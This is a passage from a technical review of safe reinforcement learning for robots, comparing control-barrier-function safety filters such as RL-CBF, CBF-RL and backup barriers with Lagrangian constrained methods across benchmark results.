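In 2019, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues published RL-CBF, an early attempt to let the filter guide learning, in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*. They describe it as the first algorithm to combine barrier-based controllers with model-free reinforcement learning. They object that if a filter is simply added, the algorithm keeps searching around the actions it proposed, even though the robot never carries them out. If a car's policy proposes to drive into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next update should start from the action the car actually took.

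RL-CBF therefore adds up all the corrections that the filter made in earlier rounds of training and includes them in the next proposal. The executed action has three parts:

u = u_RL(x) + u_bar(x) + u_CBF(x)

The first is the policy network's output, the second is the sum of past corrections, and the third is the filter's new correction. Suppose the braking robot's policy network proposes 0 in the first round and the filter subtracts 2. In the second round, the combined proposal is 0 − 2 = −2 even if the policy network hasn't changed, and it needs no further correction. If the policy adds random noise to explore, half of its proposals now brake harder than 2 m/s² and reach the simulator unchanged, compared with 2.3 percent before. The sum of corrections moves the search to the edge of the aliased region.

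Calculating the sum exactly would require storing every earlier policy network and solving one quadratic program for each. Cheng and colleagues instead train a second network to approximate the sum. Errors in this network do not affect safety, because the filter still checks the combined proposal. A Gaussian process learns the part of the dynamics missing from the model and supplies the filter's margin. It uses only the latest batch of about 1,000 measurements. The filter can also relax the barrier condition at a very high penalty.

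The theorem has two parts. If the filter never has to relax the condition, the system stays in the protected set with probability 1 − δ, where δ comes from the Gaussian process. The second part applies when the learner is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update may change the policy. It bounds how much worse the new combined proposal can be than the previously deployed controller:

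J(new proposal) ≥ J(previous controller) − 2λγδ_π/(1 − γ)²

Here J is the expected return, δ_π is TRPO's limit on the change in policy, and λ measures the largest expected advantage. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of λδ_π is 19,800, so the bound allows large drops in J. The bound applies to the proposal before the final correction, and it requires the exact sum of corrections. If the second network replaces that sum, the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

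Cheng and colleagues combined RL-CBF with TRPO and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm. The first task was to balance a simulated pendulum while keeping it within 1 radian of upright. Both versions stayed within this limit throughout training and quickly reached nearly the best possible return. Without the filter, TRPO and DDPG went far outside the limit and found good controllers more slowly and less reliably. In the first round, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the allowed range. By the last round, the combined proposal kept it upright without corrections from the filter.

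The theorem does not fully cover the pendulum experiment, so the safety result there is empirical. The filter's model assumed a mass and length that were both 40 percent too large. Since the effect of the torque is proportional to 1/(ml²), the real torque was about 2.7 times as effective as the model predicted. This error depends on the action, but the Gaussian process in RL-CBF models only errors that depend on the state.

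In the second task, the algorithm controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while keeping at least 2 m from its neighbours. The filter's model left out the car's drag and described the other drivers inaccurately, and all cars had random noise in their acceleration. Neither version of RL-CBF broke the distance rule, whereas almost all trials with plain TRPO or DDPG had collisions, even late in training. The TRPO version learned faster and reached a higher return than plain TRPO, but the DDPG version never found a good policy. In both tasks, Cheng and colleagues assumed that they already had a valid protected set, and they left learning one to future work.

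### CBF-RL: a filter and a penalty

RL-CBF keeps its filter after training. The aim of CBF-RL, the 2025 method whose closed-form filter and time-step analysis appeared earlier, is a policy that no longer needs one. Yang and colleagues filter every action during training and also add a penalty to the reward:

r_cbf = min(∇h · u₀ + ah, 0) + exp(−‖u₀ − u‖²/σ²) − 1

This version is for a system whose action is its velocity. The first term measures how much the proposal violates the barrier condition. The remaining terms add a penalty that grows with the correction but never exceeds 1. For the braking robot at 1.5 m and 2 m/s, with σ = 2, the total penalty is zero for a proposal of −2, about −1.6 for 0 and −4.0 for 4. The penalty therefore differs between these proposals, although they all lead to the same braking.

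The printed algorithm stores the positions that the proposed and filtered velocities would have produced, the actual next position, and the reward. The stored transition includes no action, so it is unclear whether the PPO update uses the probability of the proposed action or the filtered one. The penalty, however, does depend on the proposed velocity.

Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately on a point robot that had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. They trained each variant for 1,500 steps in 4,096 parallel environments and tested it in 1,000 random ones. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal when trained without domain randomization (random changes to the simulated dynamics).

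| Used in training | Filter at run time | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | yes | 99.0% |
| Filter and penalty | no | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | no | 91.9% |
| Filter only | yes | 98.8% |
| Filter only | no | 38.7% |
| Neither | no | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one. This is consistent with action aliasing, since the first policy received no penalty for proposing unsafe actions during training, while the second at least experienced collisions.

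For a policy that has to run without a filter, most of the benefit came from the penalty. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in only eight more of the 1,000 test environments than the one trained with the penalty alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The penalty was also very strong. Its weight was 100, while a collision was penalized by 1, so violating the barrier condition by 0.01 was penalized as much as hitting an obstacle.

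The training filter had clearer benefits during training, where it prevented violations and sped up learning. When training included random velocity disturbances scaled to 20 percent of the top speed, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded 91.7 percent of the time without a runtime filter, compared with 87.6 percent for the policy trained with the penalty alone. With its runtime filter, the policy trained with both stayed at 99.0 percent. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so part of these differences could come from the random start of training.

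### What the humanoid did without a filter

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, the same model of humanoid that Chen and colleagues had fitted with a safety index. The policy sets target positions for 12 leg joints 50 times a second. For obstacle avoidance, the barrier is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, both treated as cylinders. For stairs, it is the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, to keep the robot from catching its toes.

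On the real robot, the policies ran without a filter. A depth camera located the obstacles, and the robot changed its velocity to avoid them even when following the command would have caused a collision. It then climbed wooden stairs with 14 cm risers without seeing the terrain, using only the sensors in its body. It also climbed rough and smooth concrete stairs outdoors, as well as stairs with 30 cm risers, where the robot caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier terms. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of trials, so these results don't show how often the robot would fail.

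Removing the filter also removes the safety guarantee for each step. A filter checks every action in the robot's current state. Training with a penalty only makes unsafe proposals less common in the states the policy visited during training, and nothing corrects the unsafe proposals that remain. If one action in 10,000 is unsafe, about 9.5 percent of 1,000-step episodes contain at least one unsafe action. The same policy had a success rate of 99.0 percent with its filter and 92.7 percent without it, which suggests that such errors matter in practice.

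Yang and colleagues argue for removing the filter anyway because a humanoid has little computing time to spare and its state estimates are noisy. With a single constraint, the closed-form solution takes hardly any time to compute, so noise is the stronger reason. However, the policy uses the same noisy sensors. Training may help it tolerate the errors, but doesn't replace the filter's check.

### Optimal policies behind a filter

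*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that keeping the filter need not limit how good the policy can become. The theorem assumes a perfect filter. In every state of the largest control invariant set, such a filter returns an action that is certain to keep the system in that set, and it leaves every such action unchanged.

The argument compares two problems. In the first, the learner may choose any policy that keeps the state in the set. In the second, it may propose any action, but the filter corrects unsafe ones. A filtered policy executes only safe actions, so it is also allowed in the first problem and earns the same return there. The filter leaves safe policies unchanged, so they earn the same return in both problems. The best achievable returns are therefore equal. If training gets within ε of the best return in the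 filtered environment, the filtered policy's return is also within ε of the best safe policy's.

The replacement action can be any safe action, not only the nearest one, because the policy can learn to propose the best action itself.

By the theorem, every training run also stays safe, and an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges on the filtered one. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and action aliasing can still leave large regions without a learning signal. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms generally have no convergence proof that the theorem could extend to the filtered problem. The theorem also requires the filter to stay fixed over time, and RL-CBF's filter changes while its Gaussian process is still learning.

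Most barrier filters are more restrictive than the theorem requires, and the braking robot shows how much this can hurt performance. Suppose the robot starts at 2.5 m, moving at its top speed of 2 m/s, and has to get within 1 cm of the 0.5 m line as quickly as possible.

| Filter | Shortest time |
|---|---|
| Largest control invariant set, acts only at the edge | about 1.2 s |
| Smaller set d ≥ 0.5 + v²/4, acts only at the edge | 1.4 s |
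| Largest set with the barrier condition, α(h) = 2h | about 2.6 s |

The third filter protects exactly the same states as the first, but it also rejects actions that would keep the robot in the set while reducing the margin too quickly. The theorem therefore requires more than a valid barrier for the largest set. In discrete time, the condition h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ)h(xₜ) is maximally permissive only if γ = 1 and h describes the largest set. Like a steep α, a γ close to 1 leaves less margin for model errors.

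Oh and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They had no exact perfect filter for an environment with more than 40 observed quantities, so they trained neural approximations. One filter accepts an action if a learned value function rates it as safe. The other simulates the action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car would come to a safe stop. They trained SAC policies with each filter and compared them with SAC policies trained without a filter, whose training episodes ended after a violation.

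In five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some because its network made errors, but there were fewer than with unfiltered SAC. When the car had to reach a goal among pillars, the final returns were about the same with and without the filters. When the car was rewarded for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall, the policy with the simulation-based filter learned faster and ended with a higher return than unfiltered SAC.

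Filtering can't have raised the best possible return in this second result, because plain SAC could have learned any safe policy available with the filter. Plain SAC evidently had not found the best one. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by cutting short the many trials that would have ended at the wall. The experiments are consistent with the theorem but do not test its main claim directly, because neither the perfect filter nor the best safe return was known.

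### Training through a backup barrier

The method of Yun and colleagues addresses both sources of lost performance, an overly restrictive filter and a missing learning signal. In the first phase, they train the backup policy that enlarges the protected set. In the second, they freeze the backup policy and attach the resulting filter to the task policy as a differentiable layer. This layer solves the backup barrier's quadratic program, which has too many conditions for a closed-form solution. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the task policy through the layer, which stays in place after training.

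Yun and colleagues prove that if a network can approximate any continuous policy, then adding the layer lets it approximate any continuous policy that meets the layer's conditions. Projection onto a convex set never moves two points further apart, and it leaves safe actions unchanged. If the network's output is within ε of a safe policy's action, the projected output is therefore within ε too. The proof does not show that training will find such a policy, since the layer's derivative still removes some directions of the gradient.

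They also prove a more limited version of optimality. The best policy behind the layer is the best of all policies that the layer's conditions allow. It is the best safe policy overall only if those conditions allow an optimal safe policy. The theorem does not require the largest control invariant set.

In both test tasks, the path to follow left the safe set by design. The table shows the tracking errors of the methods that kept a safety mechanism at run time. Each error is an interquartile mean over 10 training runs, which leaves out the best and worst quarters. Each percentage is the share of 10,000 episodes without a violation.

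| Method | Vehicle, sideways error | Safe episodes | Quadrotor, position error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-RL with its filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Hand-designed backup policy | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Learned backup policy | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

Model predictive shielding also uses a backup policy, but switches to it completely when the proposed action would make a safe recovery impossible. It had more time to recover than the two backup barriers but still did worse on position than the learned one. The vehicle's speed error was larger with the learned backup policy than with the hand-designed one (0.80 m/s compared with 0.43 m/s) because the reward gave more weight to staying on the path.

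The large errors of CBF-RL reflect its barriers more than its way of training. Yun and colleagues had to supply a barrier for each task, and for the quadrotor they used a high-order barrier on altitude. Thrust appears in the second derivative of altitude, while the rotation rates appear only in higher derivatives. Enforcing the barrier condition could therefore adjust the thrust but not turn the drone, which must turn to fly a loop under a ceiling. A backup barrier predicts a whole manoeuvre, so its conditions also cover the effects of rotation.

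Yun and colleagues then found that the layer alone kept the quadrotor safe, while training through it reduced tracking errors. When they removed the layer from a trained policy, no episode stayed within the limit. The reward encouraged the policy to follow a path through the ceiling, and the layer had always prevented it from getting there. When they trained a policy without the layer and added it only afterwards, every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45 percent larger than those of the policy trained with it.

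Training through the layer took 4.35 hours for the vehicle and 12.75 hours for the quadrotor on one GPU, far longer than training the backup policies. Because safety doesn't depend on this phase, a designer could stop it early and lose only performance. The safety guarantee requires a deterministic model that matches the machine, and Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real hardware. They suggest that a differentiable simulator could replace the model's equations, but the linear conditions would then be approximate and need an extra margin.

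## Experimental comparisons with Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method needs neither a barrier nor a model. It needs only a cost next to the reward, which makes it an obvious baseline for barrier filters. It looks for a policy π that maximises

J(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

where J is the expected return, C is the expected total cost of an episode and b is the cost limit. The multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how much extra return a unit of cost must bring to be worthwhile.

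### The multiplier at a cost limit of zero

Training alternates between two updates. The algorithm improves the policy while λ stays fixed, then compares the average cost Ĉ of the latest episodes with the limit and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + κ(Ĉ − b))

where κ is a step size. Costs above the limit raise λ, and costs below it lower λ.

The multiplier increases only after violations have happened. Suppose a shortcut through a forbidden area adds 5 to the return and counts as one violation, so taking it is worthwhile until λ exceeds 5. If λ starts at zero, b = 0, κ = 0.1 and the robot takes the shortcut once per episode, λ grows by 0.1 per iteration and needs 50 iterations to reach 5. With 30 episodes per iteration, that means 1,500 violations. A larger κ would shorten this phase, but λ would then jump after a single batch with unusually many violations.

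When the cost limit b is positive, the Lagrange multiplier λ falls again once the policy stays below the limit. With b = 0, λ can't fall because the estimated cost Ĉ is never negative, so a series of early accidents can leave the policy too cautious for the rest of training. λ also reacts more weakly as violations become rare. A policy that violates the constraint in 1 percent of episodes has a 74 percent chance of completing a batch of 30 episodes without a violation, in which case λ doesn't change.

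Sometimes no finite multiplier λ brings the cost to zero. Suppose that cutting a corner to a depth p adds √p to the return and p to the cost. The best depth for a given λ is then 1/(4λ²), which is 0.01 for λ = 5 and 0.0001 for λ = 50 but never zero. With a cost limit of b = 0.01, λ could settle at 5.

### Return, episode cost and cost rate

Zhao and colleagues compared the implicit safe set algorithm with Lagrangian training using three measures from Safety Gym. The return and the episode cost are the average total reward and average total cost per episode over the last five epochs of training. The cost rate is the average cost over all of training.

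The two cost measures can differ widely. If a policy breaks the rule once per episode in the first half of training and never afterwards, its final episode cost is zero, but its cost rate is half that of a policy that breaks the rule once per episode throughout. The episode cost therefore matters most for a robot that trains in simulation, and the cost rate matters most for one that trains in the real world.

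The cost depends on the kind of obstacle. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through, and each step inside one adds a cost equal to the robot's depth in the circle, so ten steps at a depth of 0.1 add a total cost of 1. Pillars are solid, and each step in contact with one adds a cost of 1.

### Eight tasks in Safety Gym

In six tasks, the Point robot had to drive to a goal, and in the other two it had to push a box there. Each task had one or four obstacles of size 0.05 or 0.15. Zhao and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds and set the cost limit to zero. The baselines were

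- plain PPO, which ignores the cost
- PPO-Lagrangian
- constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost within each policy update
- PPO-SL, which corrects actions with a linear model of the next cost, learned from data collected in advance

The implicit safe set algorithm, which filtered the actions of a PPO policy, had zero episode cost and zero cost rate in all eight tasks. The table gives the other results as multiples of plain PPO's.

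| Task | Filter: return | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: episode cost | PPO-Lagrangian: cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.05 | 1.077 | 1.003 | 1.587 | 0.859 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.05 | 0.961 | 0.983 | 0.702 | 0.797 |
| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.15 | 1.008 | 1.086 | 0.338 | 0.760 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.15 | 0.895 | 0.948 | 0.581 | 0.645 |
| Goal, 1 pillar, 0.15 | 1.056 | 0.968 | 0.196 | 0.239 |
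| Goal, 4 pillars, 0.15 | 0.965 | 1.035 | 0.105 | 0.159 |
| Push, 1 hazard, 0.15 | 0.841 | 1.124 | 0.356 | 0.384 |
| Push, 4 hazards, 0.15 | 0.727 | 0.720 | 0.631 | 0.748 |

With one small hazard, PPO-Lagrangian ended with a higher episode cost than PPO, which does nothing to avoid the hazard. A robot rarely hits such a small hazard, so the multiplier responds to few violations, and the average over the last epochs depends on few events. The table of results does not report the spread between seeds, so 1.587 may be partly due to chance.

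PPO-Lagrangian did best with pillars. A pillar blocks the robot's way, so avoiding it also helps the robot reach its goal. Reward and safety therefore conflict less than they do with a hazard.

The filter appears to lose the most return in the pushing task with one hazard, where its return was about a quarter below PPO-Lagrangian's. However, it had no episode cost in that task, while PPO-Lagrangian still had 36 percent of PPO's. With four hazards, the two methods had almost the same return, but PPO-Lagrangian still had 63 percent of PPO's episode cost.

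Zhao and colleagues report that the filter reached 95 ± 9 percent of the return of safe reinforcement learning methods. This is the average of 24 ratios, one for each combination of eight tasks and three safe baselines. The ratios range from 0.75 to 1.09 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the 9 percent reflects variation across tasks and baselines, not uncertainty due to random seeds. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian alone, the average is 96 percent.

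CPO also failed to reach zero cost in any task. PPO-SL often had about the same cost as plain PPO. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to PPO-SL's linear approximation and its use of the user's rule as the constraint, which may leave no safe action.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with the four-legged Doggo in the goal task with one hazard of size 0.15. The filtered policy again had no violations, and it had the highest return. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had lower returns than plain PPO. They conclude that these methods struggle to learn complex walking and point to similar results in the original Safety Gym benchmark. The filter took a lot of computation to run because its search was slow.

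### Unequal information and default settings

The filter could test each action in the simulator before the robot carried it out, while the baselines learned only from actions the robot had already taken. All methods trained with 30,000 steps per iteration, not counting the steps that the filter simulated and then undid. Some of those tests entered a hazard, but they don't count as violations because the filter reset the simulator afterwards.

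The safety index also requires the distance to each obstacle and its rate of change, while the policies observe obstacles through a simulated lidar with 16 readings per type of object. The experiment therefore compares a filter that has an exact model with learning without a model, so it can't separate the benefit of the barrier condition from the benefit of the model.

The baselines may also have done worse than they could have. Zhao and colleagues used the default settings that Safety Gym's developers had tuned by hand, and changed only the cost limit for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. Their list of settings doesn't include the multiplier's starting value or step size. They set the filter's k by obstacle size, using 0.375 for small obstacles and 0.5 for large ones. A stronger baseline could have assigned a cost in a wider circle around each hazard, so that the multiplier would adjust before the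 robot reached the hazard.

The discrete-time theorem doesn't fully cover the filter's settings either. The experiments used η = 0, but the theorem requires a positive η so that a robot outside the protected set returns to it. This matters little for a robot that starts inside, because the condition still keeps φ at or below zero. The margin σ matters more. It must be positive for the theorem to keep the robot in the safe set from one step to the next, but the list of index parameters contains no σ. Without it, a robot that swings past a hazard could end a step slightly inside the circle while moving away, and the filter would accept this action. The tasks with four obstacles may also break the assumption that only one is critical at a time.

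The zero costs are therefore an experimental result, and even a long run without violations leaves some risk. If steps were independent, ten million without a violation would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only violation rates above about three in ten million. A robot making ten decisions per second takes ten million steps in less than 12 days, so it could still commit about three violations in that period. Steps in the same run are not independent, so the evidence is even weaker.

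### Other benchmarks

One problem with such comparisons is that each study uses its own tasks and versions of the baselines. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and Li, 2023) provides a common set of robots, tasks, constraints and safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and compares on-policy algorithms. A shared implementation makes it easier to notice a badly tuned baseline. However, *GUARD* has the same lead author as the implicit safe set study, so it isn't an independent check on that study.

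*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares several ways to enforce safe actions, both against each other and against unprotected learning. Masking offers the policy only safe actions. Other methods project an unsafe action onto the safe set, or replace it with a sampled safe action or a fail-safe one. Some versions also penalise corrections or train on the executed action. These experiments help a designer choose between filters, but they don't compare filters with Lagrangian methods.

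Nor do the experiments with learned filters by Oh and colleagues. Two studies from 2026 do include Lagrangian baselines.

### A lane and a ceiling

Yun and colleagues compared their backup barriers with SAC-Lagrangian, CPO and two versions of SAC with a fixed penalty for violations. The table uses the same error and safety measures as the earlier comparison of filters.

| Method | Vehicle, sideways error | Safe episodes | Quadrotor, position error | Safe episodes |
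|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| SAC, low penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Learned backup barrier | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

On the vehicle task, SAC-Lagrangian tracked the path as well as the backup barrier did, but it left the lane in 70 percent of episodes, once by 1.03 m. The path swings 2.5 m to each side, but the lane limit is 1.8 m. Even a perfect controller would have a sideways error of about 0.35 m if it stayed in the lane. Reward and safety therefore conflict on every swing, which makes the task hard for a method that trades one against the other.

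Counting safe episodes is also a strict test for a method that limits an average. Each vehicle episode has 400 steps, so if each step had an independent 0.3 percent chance of a violation, only 30 percent of episodes would have none. Real violations tend to cluster, so SAC-Lagrangian's share of unsafe steps was probably higher than 0.3 percent.

The results of Lagrangian training also depended heavily on the random seed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the typical share of safe episodes per training run was 0 to 67 percent on the vehicle task and 19 to 100 percent on the quadrotor task.

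The fixed high penalty was far safer than the multiplier. It had no violations on the vehicle task, and its worst violation on the quadrotor task was 4 mm. Its position error there was slightly lower than the 1.34 m of the barrier with a hand-designed backup policy, although the confidence intervals overlap. SAC-Lagrangian's poor safety record therefore does not reflect a general limit of learning from costs without a model. The multiplier may have stayed too low or changed too much during training. However, a designer has to find a suitable penalty by trial and error, and a high one can make the policy too cautious. On the vehicle task, the policy trained with the fixed penalty had twice the sideways error of the learned backup barrier.

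The backup barriers again had more information than the baselines because they used the exact equations of motion. The results cover only the trained policies, so they don't show how often each baseline broke the rule during training.

### Six tasks with a learned model

Kushwaha and Biron gave their filter less information, only a linear model learned from data. Their comparison with SAC-Lagrangian gives a mixed picture.

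The filter's linear model failed on Walker because of ground contact, while SAC-Lagrangian's multiplier didn't need a model. SAC-Lagrangian had less than a tenth as many violations as the filter and a slightly higher return, 2,801 compared with 2,607. On HalfCheetah, both methods exceeded the speed limit most of the time, and the filter's return was a third of SAC-Lagrangian's.

On CartPole, SAC-Lagrangian's returns were low and varied widely. On the balancing task, they averaged 34.0 with a standard deviation of 33.4, compared with 88.6 for the filter. Kushwaha and Biron attribute this to a multiplier that oscillates and penalises the policy too much before settling. With three seeds, a single failed run could greatly lower such an average.

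It is hard to say which method was safer overall, because the study's two safety measures give conflicting results. The filter had a lower violation rate than SAC-Lagrangian on five tasks and a higher one on the sixth, but its episode cost was lower on only one task and higher on the other five. On the CartPole balancing task, for example, the filter had a violation rate of zero but a cost of 9.6, compared with 1.7 for SAC-Lagrangian. The filter was better on both measures only on HalfCheetah, and SAC-Lagrangian only on Walker.

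In all three comparisons in the next table, the Lagrangian method learned only from observed transitions, rewards and costs.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Yun and colleagues | Kushwaha and Biron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 Point tasks, 5 seeds | 2 tracking tasks, 10 seeds | 6 tasks, 3 seeds |
| Filter's information | Exact simulator | Exact equations | Learned linear model |
| Violations in training, filter | None | Not compared | Frequent on the running robots |
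| Violations in training, Lagrangian | 16–86% of PPO's cost rate | Not compared | Not compared |
| Violations after training, filter | None | None in 10,000 episodes per task | 0–83% of steps |
| Violations after training, Lagrangian | 11–159% of PPO's episode cost | 70% and 41% of episodes | 0.5–98% of steps |
| Return | Filter at 75–109% of Lagrangian | Similar sideways error on one task, filter clearly better on the other | Filter higher on 2 tasks, Lagrangian on 4 |

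### Choosing by task

A filter is the better choice when the designer has a valid barrier and an accurate model or simulator, as with wheeled robots among known obstacles or a drone under a ceiling. In the experiments on such tasks, the filters prevented the violations that remained under Lagrangian training, usually while only slightly reducing the return. Where the filter reduced performance, as with the hand-designed backup policy, a better barrier recovered much of the loss.

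Without a valid barrier or an accurate model, a filter can be less safe and less useful than a multiplier, as it was on Walker. A Lagrangian method is then workable if the robot trains in simulation and occasional violations after training do little harm. If any violation is unacceptable, the designer has to change the machine or its task until a valid barrier exists, for example by lowering the robot's top speed.

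A Lagrangian method also suits harm that accumulates, such as motor wear. The budget is then normally positive, so the multiplier can fall as well as rise. A barrier could enforce the same limit if the remaining budget were added as a state variable, but this requires predicting how much of the budget each action uses.

### Combining barriers and multipliers

Some hybrids keep the Lagrangian method but use violations of the barrier condition as the cost. At 1.5 m and 2 m/s, the braking robot has not broken the user's rule, so an ordinary cost is zero. But if it holds its speed, ḣ is 1 m/s below the minimum allowed by the barrier condition with α(h) = 2h, so the new cost is 1. The multiplier can then increase in response to dangerous driving before the robot gets too close to the obstacle.

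Ma, Liu and colleagues take a similar approach when they jointly train a safety index and a policy, as do Yang, Jiang and colleagues with their neural barrier certificate. Yun and colleagues point out that Lagrangian training with neural certificates still gives no formal guarantee.

A single multiplier also penalizes violations equally in every state. If it rises because of one narrow passage, the policy may become more cautious everywhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. This can raise the penalty in the passage alone, but the network has to learn the right multipliers for states that rarely appear in training.

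Another kind of hybrid divides the constraints between the two methods. A delivery robot could use a filter to keep its distance from people and a multiplier to limit its energy use. The learner has to calculate energy use from the action the robot carries out, because the filter's correction may use more energy than the action the policy proposed. If the filter often has to brake so hard that the robot exceeds its energy budget, adjusting the multiplier alone cannot satisfy both constraints. The policy has to learn to approach people more slowly, so that the filter rarely intervenes.

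The multiplier can also be used to train the policy on the same rule that the filter enforces. The CBF-RL experiments suggest this could help, since a fixed penalty for unsafe proposals made the policy much safer when it ran without its filter. With a multiplier, the designer would not have to choose the size of that penalty. The cost has to be calculated from the proposed actions, because the filter removes violations from the executed actions and λ would otherwise stay at zero. A cost limit slightly above zero would let λ fall again once the policy proposes few unsafe actions, while the filter corrects those that remain.
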